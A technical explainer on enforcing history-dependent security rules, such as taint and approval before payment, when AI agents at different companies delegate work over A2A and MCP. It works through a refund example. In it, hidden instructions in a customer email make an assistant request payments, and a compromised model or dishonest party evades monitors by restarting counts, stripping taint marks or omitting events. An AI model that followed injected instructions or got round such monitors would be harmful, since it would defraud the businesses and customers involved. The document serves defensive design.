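# Carrying action history and taint between AI agents run by different organizations

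## Why rules about past actions fail when a task changes hands

Many security rules for AI agents depend on what an agent has already done. A company may forbid its assistant to send anything outside the company after reading a stranger's web page, or to pay an invoice before a manager approves it. Enforcing these rules requires a record of earlier events, which ordinary software can keep within one company. But when the agent hands part of its task to an agent or tool run by another company, that company usually receives the request without any account of what led to it. MCP and A2A, the two common protocols for such hand-offs, define no shared, verifiable record of past actions.

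### Agents, tool servers and two protocols

An agent is a language model that can act. In the loop that *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes, the model reads its context (the text it works from) and proposes a tool call, such as "send email" with its parameters. Ordinary software executes the call, and the result joins the context for the next step. The order of the calls isn't fixed in advance but depends on the context, which includes retrieved documents, tool results and messages from other agents. An attacker may have written any of these, and planting instructions in them is called prompt injection. *From Prompt Injections to Protocol Exploits*, a 2025 survey by Ferrag, Tihanyi and colleagues, cites work in which attacks that adapt to a defence got past it in more than half of cases. That rate applies to the models of the time, but designers of security software for agents still assume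 that an injection can succeed.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) standardizes how an agent uses tools. The application around the agent, called the host, connects to servers that each offer specific tools, such as database search or payment. According to the MCP architecture page, the host keeps the full conversation history and gives servers only the context they need. The July 2026 version also removed sessions, so each request is now independent, according to the Model Context Protocol release post (2026). A server that needs to link requests issues an identifier, such as one for a shopping basket, and the client passes it back on later calls.

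Agent2Agent (A2A) covers delegation from one agent to another. Google published it in April 2025, the first stable version followed in March 2026, and more than 150 organizations back it, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026). An agent publishes a card that describes its skills and its address. Another agent sends it a message, and the remote agent typically opens a task with its own identifier and returns the result. *A2A v1.0*, a builder's guide by Ghumare (2026), says the protocol assumes that the remote agent is "opaque", meaning that its tools, memory, model and plan stay hidden from the caller. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lists opaque execution among its guiding principles, and competing companies would probably not connect their agents otherwise. An agent that accepts a task over A2A will often call MCP servers to do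 the work.

### Writing a rule as a small machine

A history-dependent rule allows or forbids an action based on earlier actions or on data the agent has already read. The standard way to write such a rule is as a security automaton, which comes from *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000). It has a set of states *Q*, a set of starting states *Q₀* within *Q*, a set *I* of events, and a transition function *δ*: *Q* × *I* → 2^*Q*, which gives the possible next states for each state and event. If that set is ever empty, the automaton rejects. The rules below never need more than one next state, so an action is forbidden if it has no transition from the current state.

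Take the rule "no external send after untrusted content". Two states are enough.

| Current state | Agent reads untrusted content | Agent sends something outside | Agent does anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean (start) | go to Tainted | stay in Clean | stay in Clean |
| Tainted | stay in Tainted | no transition: refuse | stay in Tainted |

Under a rule that bars an agent from sending email after it has read a web page, an agent that emails a supplier, reads a web page and then emails the supplier again can send only the first message, even if the two are identical. The machine that enforces this rule stores no log, because the rule needs only one bit of information about the past. That bit is a taint, a mark showing that an untrusted or confidential source has influenced some data or an agent's working context.

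A program called a monitor runs the machine alongside the agent. The mediation layer is the ordinary software that carries out the model's tool calls and messages, and the model cannot alter it. This layer passes each action to the monitor for a verdict before the action takes effect. Schneider's monitor terminates the whole program at the first violation, which would be drastic for an assistant partway through a task. *More Enforceable Security Policies* describes automata that can suppress a single action and let the program continue.

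Every relevant event must reach the monitor, and the monitored program must be unable to overwrite the monitor's state. On the first requirement, Schneider warns that a rule about sending is only as good as its definition of "send", because a system may contain many ways to send a message, some of them hard to find.

Monitors are also limited to enforcing safety properties, which are rules whose violation shows up at a definite point in the run and cannot be repaired later. "No payment before approval" is such a rule, but "every paid order eventually ships" is not, because at no point can a monitor establish that the order will never ship. Schneider concludes that no execution monitor can exactly enforce an information-flow policy, which is a rule about influence. Whether an email *caused* a payment, for example, depends on what the agent would have done if the email had read differently,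 and a monitor observes only the run that happened. A monitor can instead enforce a stricter rule, such as treating everything after the email as influenced by it, but it will then refuse some harmless actions.

Current monitors for agents try to reduce that drawback. *Tether* (2026) presents a monitor for agents that work in a command-line terminal. When an agent transfers data directly, such as by copying a file, the monitor carries the labels along with the data, without marking the agent's whole context each time. The system in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) keeps a graph of which messages, tool results and approvals influenced a proposed action, and can require that an approval be among the action's causes.

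Rules about past actions are older than language models. *History-based Access Control for Mobile Code* (Edjlali, Acharya and Chaudhary, 1998) describes Deeds, a monitor for Java programs downloaded from the web. One of its policies let a program read local files or open a network connection, but never both, so that no file could leak. Enforcing this policy required only two yes-or-no values, which recorded whether the program had ever opened a file and whether it had ever opened a connection.

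### A refund that crosses three companies

Company A sells goods online and runs a customer-service assistant. Company B handles A's billing with its own agent. Company C offers its payment service as an MCP tool. Each company is a separate trust domain, a set of systems under one administration and one security policy.

A customer writes to A that two orders arrived broken, and asks for $300 back on each, paid to a new bank account. A's assistant reads the email, looks up the customer's private record, and delegates the refunds to B's agent over A2A, one A2A task per order. B's agent then calls C's payment tool over MCP. A and B have agreed on three rules for refunds, and each runs a monitor to enforce them:

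- **Taint rule:** no payment driven by untrusted content, unless an authorized person approves it after that content arrived.
- **Order rule:** an approval must come before any payment.
- **Count rule:** at most $500 may go out per task, where "task" means the customer's whole request.

The taint rule and the order rule overlap but differ. If a manager approves a refund on Monday and an email on Tuesday changes the bank account, the refund satisfies the order rule but violates the taint rule, because the manager never saw the new account. An approval given after the email satisfies both rules. Under the taint rule, that approval counts as an endorsement, an authorized decision to treat untrusted data as trusted from then on.

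Each rule can be written as an automaton. The taint rule has two states, clean and tainted, and approval returns it to clean. The order rule's states are unapproved and approved. The count rule needs a state for every possible total, or 50,001 states if it counts in cents, so in practice its state is stored as a single number. *TraceGrant* (2026), a framework for authorizing agents' actions, similarly keeps a remaining execution budget as part of a task's state. The three automata run side by side, and an action goes ahead only if all three have a transition for it.

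In this run nobody approves anything.

| Step | A's monitor | B's monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The customer's request opens a task at A | clean, unapproved, $0 | not running |
| 2. A's assistant reads the email | tainted, unapproved, $0 | not running |
| 3. A's assistant reads the private record | tainted, unapproved, $0 | not running |
| 4. A's assistant delegates the first refund | no change | starts: clean, approved, $0 |
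| 5. B's agent pays $300 through C | receives no event | allows it: clean, approved, $300 |
| 6. A's assistant delegates the second refund | no change | starts again: clean, approved, $0 |
| 7. B's agent pays $300 through C | receives no event | allows it: clean, approved, $300 |

If A's assistant had called C's tool itself at step 5, A's monitor would have blocked the call for both the taint and the missing approval. If a manager had then approved the two refunds, the first would have gone through and the second would have triggered the count rule at $600. B's monitor, working as designed, allowed both payments.

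B's monitor shows "approved" at step 4 because B has set it to count an authenticated request from A as an approval. A fresh monitor should start as unapproved, but approvals happen at A, so B's monitor would then refuse every refund A sent, including the properly approved ones. A restart can therefore make a rule too permissive or too strict. The taint and count rules forbid something because of an earlier event, so they allow too much when the record of that event is missing. The order rule requires an earlier event, so without the record it refuses too much until somebody loosens it, as B did.

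B could go to the other extreme and start every delegated task as tainted and unapproved. This would not fix the count rule, because B's total would still restart at $0 with each A2A task, and two approved refunds would still pay out $600. It would stop every unapproved payment, but a person at B would have to approve each refund without having seen the email. Pistoia, Banerjee and Naumann make the same complaint about history-based access control within a single program, which they say is safe but may block code that should be allowed to run.

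A's monitor did not stop the delegation at step 4 because a delegation is a message, and the rules cover payments. Schneider's warning about definitions applies here, since B's agent is one of the hidden ways A's assistant can pay. A could widen its definition to treat any request to a billing agent as a payment. That would have stopped this refund, but A would also have to guess how many payments an opaque agent will make, and for how much. The two-state automaton from the previous section would be even more restrictive. A message to B is an external send, so an assistant under that rule could delegate nothing once it had read a customer's email.

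C is no better placed, because its server receives a well-formed request with B's valid credential. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) notes that a backend's authorization check settles what the credential may do, "not what this agent should do for this task." Checking the chain of callers would not help much either. Java and .NET did this through stack inspection, which decides whether to permit a sensitive operation by checking the rights of all the code on the call stack (the functions still waiting for a result). Abadi and Fournet (2003), in *Access Control based on Execution History*, called such mechanisms "inherently partial". Pistoia and colleagues explain that code which has finished and left the stack can still have influenced what happens next. Similarly, C might learn that A asked B and B asked C, but that chain would not include the customer's email,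 even though the email influenced the request.

Steps 6 and 7 repeat another problem from the 1990s. Edjlali and colleagues warned that an attacker could break a policy by running a sequence of programs that each complied with it, and that only a history that outlives the individual program would prevent this. On one machine, the history can be stored where the next monitor will find it. Companies A, B and C have no such shared place. Schneider had noted that enforcement has the least overhead when all of an automaton's events arise at a single component, because nobody has to trust any other component and little needs to be communicated, but the refund's events arise at three companies.

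### Three ways a shared history can go wrong

Suppose A does send its monitor's state (tainted, unapproved, $0) with the first refund. B's monitor can start from that state, and it refuses the payment at step 5. The count rule takes more work, because somebody has to add up the payouts from the separate A2A tasks. Still, if everybody is honest and every message arrives intact, passing on a few facts fixes most of the problem. The hard part is that B, the receiving organization, must act on a history claim, a statement about events it did not witness. Three failures can make such a claim false, and a defence against one may not prevent the others.

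**A compromised model inside an honest organization.** The customer's email contains hidden instructions, and A's assistant follows them, but A's mediation layer and monitor still work. *Agenra* (2026), a system for authorizing agents' tool calls, assumes that attacker-written text may influence which calls the agent makes, their order and their arguments, but that the agent can't change the policy or issue approvals. The monitor should block a forbidden call even when the agent proposes it deliberately. B should therefore give no weight to a sentence such as "the manager has approved this" in the assistant's message, and accept that claim only from A's mediation layer. The same caution applies to the identifiers that MCP servers use for continuity, which the Model Context Protocol project recommends letting the model carry from one call to the next. This is convenient for a shopping basket,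 but if C counted payments under such an identifier, a compromised model at B could omit it or ask for a new one, and the total would restart from zero.

**A tampering intermediary** can alter what A sends to B even when both are honest. The intermediary may be a gateway, a hosting provider, or another agent that relays the request. It can strip the taint mark from A's message, change the amount, or attach a genuine approval from a different refund. B's monitor then starts from the wrong state, even though A's monitor has the right one.

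Suppose A's own operators are dishonest and want the payment to go through. They control the mediation layer, the monitor and whatever keys A signs with, so they can invent an approval. They can also omit a true event from the reported history. A history that lists the private record and a real approval, but leaves out the email that arrived afterwards, contains no false entry for B to find. The dishonest organization could also be later in the chain. B, which sits between A and C, could accept the taint mark from A, drop it, and send C an ordinary request for $300.

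## What A2A and MCP carry today

Before A and B invent a format for history claims, they would want to know what their messages already carry. Both protocols have fields that look relevant, including one in A2A called `history`. For each field, B needs to know whether it contains information about earlier events, who writes it, and whether anything authenticates it.

The current versions appear to be A2A 1.0.0 and the MCP revision of 28 July 2026. MuleSoft's *A2A Connector Release Notes* (2026) still list A2A 1.0.0 as the supported version in November 2026. In both specifications, "must" is binding, "should" permits exceptions, and "may" leaves the choice to the developer. A company can't base a security rule on a "may", because its partner can leave the feature out and still comply fully.

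### Inside an A2A delegation

At step 4 of the refund, A's assistant delegates the first refund to B's agent. According to the field tables in the A2A Protocol specification, the message can contain the following.

| Field | Content in the refund | Written by | What it conveys about the past |
|---|---|---|---|
| `parts` | "Refund $300 to this account" | usually A's model | only what the text claims |
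| `messageId` | a new identifier | A | nothing |
| `taskId` | empty, since B has yet to create the task | B, then repeated by A | nothing for a new task |
| `contextId` | empty, or an identifier from an earlier reply | usually B, then repeated by A | A regards the request as part of an earlier exchange |
| `referenceTaskIds` | empty, or identifiers of earlier tasks | A | A regards those tasks as related |
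| `metadata` | empty, unless A and B have agreed on a use | A | whatever A puts there |

None of these fields has its own signature. Instead, A identifies itself with a credential on every request, which B must check, and encryption protects the message in transit. B can therefore be fairly sure that a message came from A's systems, but can't tell which part of A wrote it. The model's text and the mediation layer's metadata arrive under the same credential, so B has to rely on an agreement with A that the model can't write to `metadata`. If the encrypted connection ends at a gateway, which then opens a second connection to B, the gateway can change any field.

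The `contextId` could repair the count rule. It groups related tasks, so if A sends both refunds under one context, B's monitor can add up the payouts in that context and refuse the second $300. But the field is optional, and when a message arrives without it, B may generate a new context, which restarts the total at zero. B may also let old contexts expire. The repair works only if A's mediation layer sets the field where the model can't change it, and if A wants the total to be right.

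The `history` field gives B no information about A, because it belongs to the task object that B keeps and returns to A. It holds messages the two agents exchanged, not their tool calls. B decides which messages to keep and may leave out any that came before the task existed. Under the A2A Protocol specification, clients must not rely on finding important messages there unless the parties have separately agreed on it. Even a complete transcript would omit the customer's email, which A's assistant read before it contacted B.

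The specification's sample Agent Card also contains a flag named `stateTransitionHistory`. The flag is probably left over from an earlier version, because it is missing from both the specification's table of capabilities and Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference for the same data types.

Version 1.0 added a way for a client to list its tasks, filtered by context or state. Previously, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, a client that lost its task identifiers had lost the work. With this list, A could discover that B had completed two refunds, but only after the money was gone, and A would be relying on B's own account of events.

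A2A helps more with the order rule. B's agent can pause a task in the state `TASK_STATE_AUTH_REQUIRED` and ask A for authorization. One of the specification's examples is human approval before a destructive action. B's monitor could then treat every refund as unapproved until A's manager approves it, instead of counting any authenticated request as an approval. A2A standardizes the pause but not the answer, which normally arrives through a separate channel. The companies must work out the answer's form themselves, including whether it names the amount and the bank account.

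### A signed card identifies its publisher

The Agent Card is the only A2A object with a standard signature. To sign its card, B leaves out the signature field and most default values, then writes the rest in a canonical form so that the same content always produces the same bytes. B signs those bytes with a private key and adds a header that identifies the key. A prepares the card it received in the same way and checks the signature against B's public key. The check fails if anyone has changed the card since B signed it.

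Signing a card is optional, and clients only "should" verify a signature before they trust the card. The Agentic AI Foundation calls an unsigned card "a suggestion". A forged card can also pass the check, because the header may include an address for fetching the public key, and a forger can give an address that leads to their own key. A should therefore get B's key from a source it already trusts.

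A valid signature shows that the holder of B's key published this card. The card lists B's name, address, skills and login requirements. B writes it before a task begins, and it would not change if B then paid a fraudulent refund. Leaving out B's actions is consistent with A2A's principle of opaque execution.

In the refund example, B also needs to know what A has done, but A may not have a card for B to inspect. Only an agent that accepts tasks must publish one, so A can inspect B's card. If A does publish a card, it will describe A's skills but not mention the email.

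### What full compliance still leaves open

In *A2ABREAK*, Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026) examined what could still go wrong if every party followed the A2A specification and used every protection it recommends or allows, including card signing. They used language models to turn the specification into 929 statements and then into a state machine with 37 states and 76 transitions, which they searched for harmful sequences that no requirement forbids. Three of them reviewed the 16 candidates that passed the automated checks, confirming 11, rejecting four and finding one duplicate. Their reported accuracy score assumes that the tool missed no gaps, so the true number may be higher.

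Two of the gaps matter for the refund. The first is that contexts have no owner. The specification ties a task to the client that created it, but not a context, so another authenticated client that knows a context's identifier could join it. If B totals payouts per context, another client's payouts could count against A. Worse, B could mistake an approval from another client's task for one of A's. B can prevent this by recording which client opened each context and refusing all others, but A2A 1.0 doesn't require this.

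The second gap is that each agent sees only the identity of the agent that called it. C sees B's credential, and no field names A or the customer. When a downstream agent pauses a task to request authorization, the request travels back up the chain, and the person who receives it has no standard way to tell which agent asked. Lotfi and colleagues also found that nothing verifies the skills listed on an Agent Card, even when the card is signed.

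They checked formal models of all three problems, which failed with A2A's existing protections and held with the proposed fixes. They reported the gaps in contexts and identity to A2A's maintainers, whose steering committee is working with them on changes. For lost identity, they propose a signed token that names the originator and the delegation chain. The token would leave out the customer's email, as any chain of callers would.

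Lotfi and colleagues count something as a vulnerability only if it defeats a security goal stated in the specification. A2A has no stated goal of conveying what an agent did before it sent a request, so missing history could not have been among their 11 findings.

### An MCP request stands alone

At step 5, B's agent calls C's payment tool. The request names the tool and gives its arguments, such as the amount and the account. Since July 2026, it must also include the protocol version and the client's capabilities in a field called `_meta`, and C must reject a request without them. B's client should also include its own name and version. According to Model Context Protocol's *Overview*, the protocol doesn't verify that name, and servers should not rely on it for security decisions. An authorization framework for MCP over HTTP lets C check B's access token, but that check doesn't cover the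 events that led to the request.

No required field refers to an earlier event. MCP contributors have proposed trust and sensitivity annotations, but the *Key Changes* list for the July revision does not include them.

Clients may mix unrelated tasks on one connection, so C should not infer that requests arriving over it belong together. With protocol sessions gone, C could keep a running total under a server-issued identifier, or handle, which travels as an ordinary tool argument. If C makes the handle impossible to guess, any caller that presents it must have received it from C, directly or through others. C can use the handle to connect the call to its own records, such as an earlier payment of $300, but not to learn what happened at A.

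C can also interrupt a payment to ask for more information. It returns a list of questions instead of a result, and B's client resends the original request with the answers. C could ask whether a person approves the refund, but B's client supplies the answer, so C can't distinguish a manager's approval from code that always returns yes.

### Trace identifiers correlate logs but prove nothing

Trace context is the closest thing in either protocol to a link between events at different companies. Engineers use it to follow one request through many services. It has three parts, and the main one, `traceparent`, looks like this:

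`00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-00f067aa0ba902b7-01`

The `traceparent` value contains a version number, an identifier for the whole trace, an identifier for the caller's current step, and flags that show, for example, whether the caller is recording. Each service copies the trace identifier into its own logs, replaces the step identifier with one for its own step, and passes the value on. The other two parts are `tracestate`, which holds data for particular tracing products, and `baggage`, which holds any key-value pairs an application wants to pass along.

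MCP reserves a place in `_meta` for all three. They were already in use when an MCP proposal documented them, and the proposal argued that inconsistent spellings of their names would make logs hard to correlate. A2A's *Enterprise-Ready Features for A2A Agents* recommends sending trace context in HTTP headers. The July revision of MCP also deprecated its own logging feature and suggests OpenTelemetry, a common tracing toolkit, as one replacement. Many of the records agents leave will probably end up in tracing systems.

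If all three companies log the same identifier, an investigator can use it to connect the email, the delegation and the payment after the fraud. But the identifier doesn't help C decide whether to pay, because it contains none of the events and C can't read A's log, where the email is recorded.

Nobody signs the identifier, so finding it in both companies' logs shows only that both recorded the same string. Anyone who has seen it can attach it to an unrelated request, which will then appear in the logs as part of the refund. B can also start a new trace before it calls C, and C would have no reason to suspect that an earlier one existed.

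A could put "tainted, unapproved" into `baggage`, and it would reach C if the software in between forwarded it. This marking would protect against a compromised model at A, as long as the mediation layer writes the value. A tampering gateway or a dishonest B could still delete or change it without leaving a trace.

### Comparing the two as places to enforce a rule

An MCP call names a tool and lists its arguments, so a monitor at C can recognize a payment and add $300 to a total. According to the Model Context Protocol announcement of the release candidate, gateways can read the tool's name from an HTTP header without opening the body, and servers reject requests whose header and body disagree. An A2A request, however, may be a sentence in English, in which case a monitor has to guess whether it will lead to a payment.

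A2A offers more continuity than MCP, however. Its tasks and contexts outlast a single request, a client can list them, and B can pause a task for approval. MCP's July revision moved long-running tasks from the core protocol to an extension and dropped the operation for listing them. The order and count rules are therefore easier to attach to A2A, where the customer's whole request can have a lasting identifier, but the payments are easier to recognize in MCP.

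The refund uses both A2A and MCP, and B's agent is the only link between them. Of the standard fields, only the trace context could connect B's A2A task with its MCP call to C, and B decides whether to forward it.

### Attaching a record anyway

A can add its monitor's state to a request. The proper way to do this in A2A is through an extension, which anyone can define and publish. A2A Protocol's *Extensions in A2A* explains the procedure. B declares on its Agent Card that it supports the extension, and A asks for it in a request header. Extensions can't add fields to A2A's core objects, so the monitor's state goes into `metadata`. B's reply should list the extensions it activated. Companies already extend A2A for other purposes. Google's *A2A Extensions* describes a Twilio extension that reports how quickly an agent responds, which helps in choosing an agent for voice calls. AP2, a protocol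 for purchases by agents, puts a record of what the user wants to buy into a data part of the message instead of `metadata`.

If B doesn't support the extension, B should ignore it and continue the task. By default, an A2A reply arrives only when the task has finished or paused, so A may not notice that B's confirmation is missing until after B has paid. As with a restarted monitor, if B overlooks an approval, it only blocks a legitimate refund, but if it overlooks a taint mark or running total, it lets through a payment it should have blocked.

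B can prevent this by supporting the extension and marking it as required. It must then reject any client that doesn't declare support. A has no equivalent flag, so it can only read B's card beforehand and refuse to delegate if the extension is missing. C can do something similar to B under MCP, because clients can now list extensions among their capabilities, and a server must refuse a request that depends on a capability the client hasn't declared. In both protocols, the declaration shows only that the client claims to support the format. The A2A guide tells developers to treat all extension data from outside as untrusted input, which includes history records.

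Affinidi's *Protocol extension elements* documents a commercial gateway that can reject any request lacking a given extension, before other checks run. It can also strip chosen extensions from traffic in either direction. If a record carried in an extension is missing, that is weak evidence of an attack, since an ordinary configuration setting can also remove it.

In MCP, the natural place for the record is `_meta`, under a prefix based on the company's own domain name, such as `com.example/`. The record should then reach C's code. *Support W3C Trace Context Propagation via _meta per SEP-414*, a change to MCP's Ruby toolkit, guarantees that the toolkit passes `_meta` through, as the TypeScript one does. But C's code will ignore an unfamiliar key unless somebody has written it to use that key.

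| Place for a history record | Direction in the refund | What off-the-shelf software does if it doesn't recognize the record |
|---|---|---|
| A2A: new field in a core object | A to B | should ignore it; extensions may not add such fields anyway |
| A2A: message `metadata`, under an optional extension | A to B | should ignore the extension and continue with the task |
| A2A: message `metadata`, under an extension that B requires | A to B | does not arise at B, which rejects clients that don't declare support |
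| A2A: data part in the message | A to B | may return an error for an unsupported content type, or hand the data to the model as ordinary content |
| A2A: `metadata` on a task or artifact | B to A | most likely stores or ignores it |
| A2A: Agent Card | B to A, before any task | ignores it; unsuitable for the history of one task |
| MCP: `_meta`, under a company's own prefix | B to C | passes it to the server's code, which ignores it |
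| MCP: extra tool argument | B to C | accepts or rejects it, depending on the tool's schema; the model can usually write it |
| Either: `baggage` | A to B to C | may forward it to later services, if tracing software is running; otherwise ignores it |

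## Choosing which facts about the past to send

A can attach a record to the refund in `metadata`, and B can attach one to the payment in `_meta`, but the protocols let the companies decide what those records contain. A could send its full log, the current state of its automata, or a short list of facts that A and B have agreed on.

| Option | What A would attach to the first refund |
|---|---|
| Full log | task opened; email read, with its text; private record read, with its contents; refund delegated |
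| Automaton state | tainted, unapproved, $0 |
| Agreed facts | untrusted sources: the email; private data read: yes; approvals: none; paid so far: $0 |

The log supports the most rules, because B can run it through any monitor, even for a rule that B wrote after the task began. But sending the log also gives a billing company the customer's private record, and the log grows with every step. B also has to work out what A's entries mean, because it can't tell from the name alone whether a call to `crm.lookup` reads private data.

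A's model could write a shorter summary, but a compromised model could leave out the email. Even ordinary software loses information when it condenses a history. *Ghost in the Context* (2026) tests what happens to an agent's rules when software prepares a long history for the model. Rules in protected system state survived throughout, but depending on the software, rules stored as ordinary history dropped out, became weaker, or survived only because the history ran over its size limit. *Ghost in the Context* proposes keeping rules as structured records that a deterministic monitor can evaluate. Facts about the past probably need the same treatment, so A's mediation layer should write them in a fixed format.

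### When the automaton's state is enough

Suppose A and B run the same automaton, and two different histories *g* and *h* both leave it in state *q*. B then observes some further sequence of events *w*. The next state depends only on the current state and the next event, so the automaton passes through the same states in both cases and refuses at the same point, if it refuses at all. If *δ*(*q*, *w*) stands for the state reached from *q* after all of *w*, and *q₀* is the starting state, then

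*δ*(*q₀*, *gw*) = *δ*(*q*, *w*) = *δ*(*q₀*, *hw*).

B therefore loses nothing by receiving *q* instead of the log. If the automaton has no redundant states, A also can't send any less. For any two states, some future sequence of events is acceptable from one and forbidden from the other, so a message that didn't distinguish them would lead B to the wrong verdict in one of the two cases. With the count rule, for example, B must distinguish $0 from $300, because a further $300 is acceptable only after $0.

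B can interpret the state only if it knows which rule the state belongs to. If A has revised its automaton and B still runs the old version, "state 2" could mean tainted at A and clean at B, so the message should also name the rule and its version.

Rules with time limits need more than a handful of states, but the monitor can still discard most of the log. In *Correct and Efficient Policy Monitoring, a Retrospective*, Basin, Krstić and colleagues describe monitors for rules such as "whenever *p* happens to *x*, *q* must have happened to *x* within the last three time units". For each *x*, the monitor stores only the latest time of *q* and deletes it once it is more than three time units old. If refunds may go only to accounts that a manager approved in the last three days, A needs to send only the latest approval time for each account, even if managers have approved the same account a hundred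 times.

### Sending what is left of the rule

B can also receive the rule and its state together. Bauer and Falcone (2011), in *Decentralised LTL monitoring*, designed monitors that pass around the part of a rule that remains to be checked. They write rules in linear temporal logic (LTL), a notation for statements about sequences of events. The order rule becomes "¬pay **U** approve", meaning no payment until an approval. After each event, the monitor rewrites the formula into a condition on the events still to come:

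- After an approval, the formula becomes "true", and there is nothing left to check.
- After a payment without an approval, it becomes "false", which is a violation.
- After anything else, it stays as it was.

The rewritten formula serves the same purpose as the automaton's state. In a distributed system, however, B's monitor can't observe approvals at A, so it must not assume that none happened. Instead, it replaces "approve" with "approve, one step ago" and sends the formula to a monitor that can check for the approval.

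Bauer and Falcone proved that any verdict a local monitor reaches is correct for the whole system. They also proved that if a central monitor that sees every event would reach a verdict, some local monitor reaches it at most *n* steps later, where *n* is the number of components. They then simulated three components with 1,000 random formulas at each of six sizes. The local monitors exchanged about a quarter as many messages as it would take to send every event to a central monitor. For common patterns of rules, they exchanged between 4% and 22% as many, and the average delay was well under 1% of the run. These comparisons don't account for message length, and a formula can grow as the monitor rewrites it, although simplification limited this growth in the simulations.

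The method is a poor fit for the refund. A warning that arrives two steps late is still useful in a car, one of the method's intended settings, but by then a payment may be impossible to recover. The method also assumes that every message arrives by the next tick of a shared clock. Basin, Gras and colleagues point out in *Scalable Online Monitoring of Distributed Systems* that the monitors must synchronize at every point in the run, which would be hard for three companies connected over the internet.

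### A rule that the sender doesn't know

Suppose B forbids its agent from sending anything to an outside service if the task has touched private customer data, and A doesn't know about this rule. A's assistant read the customer's private record at step 3, and a manager has since approved the refund. A's automata are at "clean, approved, $0". They would be in the same state if the assistant had skipped the private record, because none of A's three rules depends on whether it was read. B must refuse the payment if the record was read and allow it if it wasn't, but B receives the same message either way, so no software at B can tell the two cases apart.

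B could give its rule to A, and A could run that automaton as well and send B its state. This might work between two long-standing partners. It is less attractive for a billing company with hundreds of clients, because the company would have to update every client whenever it changed a rule and may prefer to keep its fraud rules secret.

Agreeing on a list of facts to send avoids most of this. A and B can agree that A always reports whether a task has touched private data, even though A has no rule about it. B can then write any rule that uses the listed facts, and change it without telling A. But the list has to anticipate what B will need. If B later wants to refuse refunds to customers who joined within the past week, and the list doesn't include the joining date, the two companies have to negotiate again or fall back on the log.

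The organizations also have to agree on what each fact means. *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) presents a Python library that offers an agent only the tools allowed at the current stage of a conversation. Sikaroudi tested it on simulated airline customers who pushed back when asked to confirm a change. A standard agent running gpt-4.1 made changes without a clear "yes" in 13 of 50 tasks, or in 12 if "go ahead" counts as a yes. The agent using Concordat made no such changes, but Concordat treated any customer message containing "yes", "yep" or "yeah" as consent. Sikaroudi notes that "yes, but not that one" would pass. Developers within one company can look up how the software defines "confirmed", but a partner that receives only the word may assume it means a signed form.

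### What a sender gains by leaving events out

With any of the three options, B depends on what A chooses to report. Suppose every event A reports is genuine, but A leaves some out. Any approval in the report must have happened, because leaving out events can't create one. But A can make it appear that the task read nothing untrusted by leaving out the email.

More generally, let *R* be the set of reported events and *T* the set of events that actually happened, so that *R* ⊆ *T*. Some claims, once true, stay true no matter which events are added. If such a claim holds for *R*, it also holds for *T*, so B can rely on it even if the report omits events.

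Kelbert and Pretschner, in *Decentralized Distributed Data Usage Control* (2014), proved a result of this kind for monitors that each see part of a distributed system. Usage control restricts what people may do with data after they receive it. If a monitor's own events show that something happened, or that it happened at least *m* times, this is also true of the whole system, and the monitor doesn't need to consult any others. To establish that something never happened, or happened at most *m* times, a monitor generally needs information from every system where the event could have occurred. The proofs concern honest monitors with a partial view, but a dishonest sender's report is also a subset of the true events, so the same argument applies to it.

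| Claim that would permit the refund | Can A make it look true by hiding events? |
|---|---|
| A manager approved this refund | no |
| At least two different people approved it | no |
| The task has read nothing untrusted | yes, by hiding the email |
| At most $500 has gone out | yes, by hiding a payment |
| Nobody has withdrawn the approval | yes, by hiding the withdrawal |
| The approval came after all untrusted content | yes, by hiding content that arrived later |

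The taint rule depends on the last claim. A more specific approval would help when A hides a later email that changed the bank account. If the approval names the amount and the account, B can compare them with the payment and see that the account doesn't match, even if B never learns about the email. This check stops the attack that matters most here, but it doesn't protect the taint rule from omissions in general.

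To check the other claims that A can falsify, B would have to ask every system that might have recorded an event that contradicts them. Kelbert and Pretschner show how to list these systems, which are the ones that hold a copy of the data and can perform the event in question. In the refund example, these systems include every agent and tool that worked on the task for A, which A2A is designed to hide from B. B must therefore either trust A or treat the task as tainted unless an approval shows otherwise, though it can detect some gaps using the methods in "Checking a history that arrives".

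Some facts also stay true longer than others. In one of Kelbert and Pretschner's example rules, only one person may edit a document at a time, and nobody may edit it once the chief financial officer has archived it. Before each edit, an employee's monitor has to check whether somebody else is editing, because that keeps changing. Once it finds that the document has been archived, it can refuse every later edit without checking again. Similarly, A needs to report only once that the task has read the email, but a report that "$300 remains" may be out of date as soon as somebody else pays.

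In 2015 the same two researchers, Kelbert and Pretschner, built a system on these results, which they describe in *A Fully Decentralized Data Usage Control Enforcement Infrastructure* using an insurance company as the example. It enforces rules such as "at least two clerks must approve a contract before it goes to the customer". Each site has its own monitor, and the monitors publish relevant changes through a distributed database. The design assumes that the database is always available and consistent, and that the people it controls lack administrator rights. These assumptions are reasonable for an insurer's clerks but don't hold between A and B, because A's administrators control A's monitor and can stop it from publishing.

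### Merging branches that ran in parallel

A's assistant may delegate two refunds at once, which splits the task's history into branches. When the results come back, A has to combine the branches' histories.

For taint, A takes the union of the sets of untrusted sources. If one branch read the email and the other read the email and a web page, the merged set contains both sources. Reordering or duplicating the reports doesn't change the result, since *X* ∪ *Y* = *Y* ∪ *X* and *X* ∪ *X* = *X*. This is useful on networks, where software often resends a message when it isn't sure the first copy arrived. A lost report can change the result, however, because it has the same effect as an omission.

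To handle endorsements, A can keep two sets that only grow, *U* for untrusted sources and *E* for endorsed ones, and merge each by union. The task counts as clean when *U* ⊆ *E*. If A kept a single set and deleted the email once a manager endorsed it, a late duplicate from one of the branches would put the email back, and the monitor would then refuse a refund that the manager had properly approved.

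Rules about order need a graph, because a single list can't represent concurrent events. Each event is a point, and an arrow runs from one event to another if the same agent performed the first before the second, or if the first is the sending of a message and the second is its receipt. If a path leads from an approval to a payment, the approval came first. If no path connects them in either direction, the graph doesn't show which came first.

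Checking every possible order is impractical. Two branches of ten events each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and a third such branch raises the number to about 5.6 trillion. *Monitoring Data Usage in Distributed Systems* (Basin, Harvan and colleagues, 2013) notes that checking partially ordered histories for compliance is intractable in general. It identifies classes of rules for which checking a single representative order gives the right answer, and shows with real-world data that this approach is feasible. The order rule is even simpler to check. If no path leads from an approval to the payment, at least one possible order puts the payment first, and the monitor should refuse the payment.

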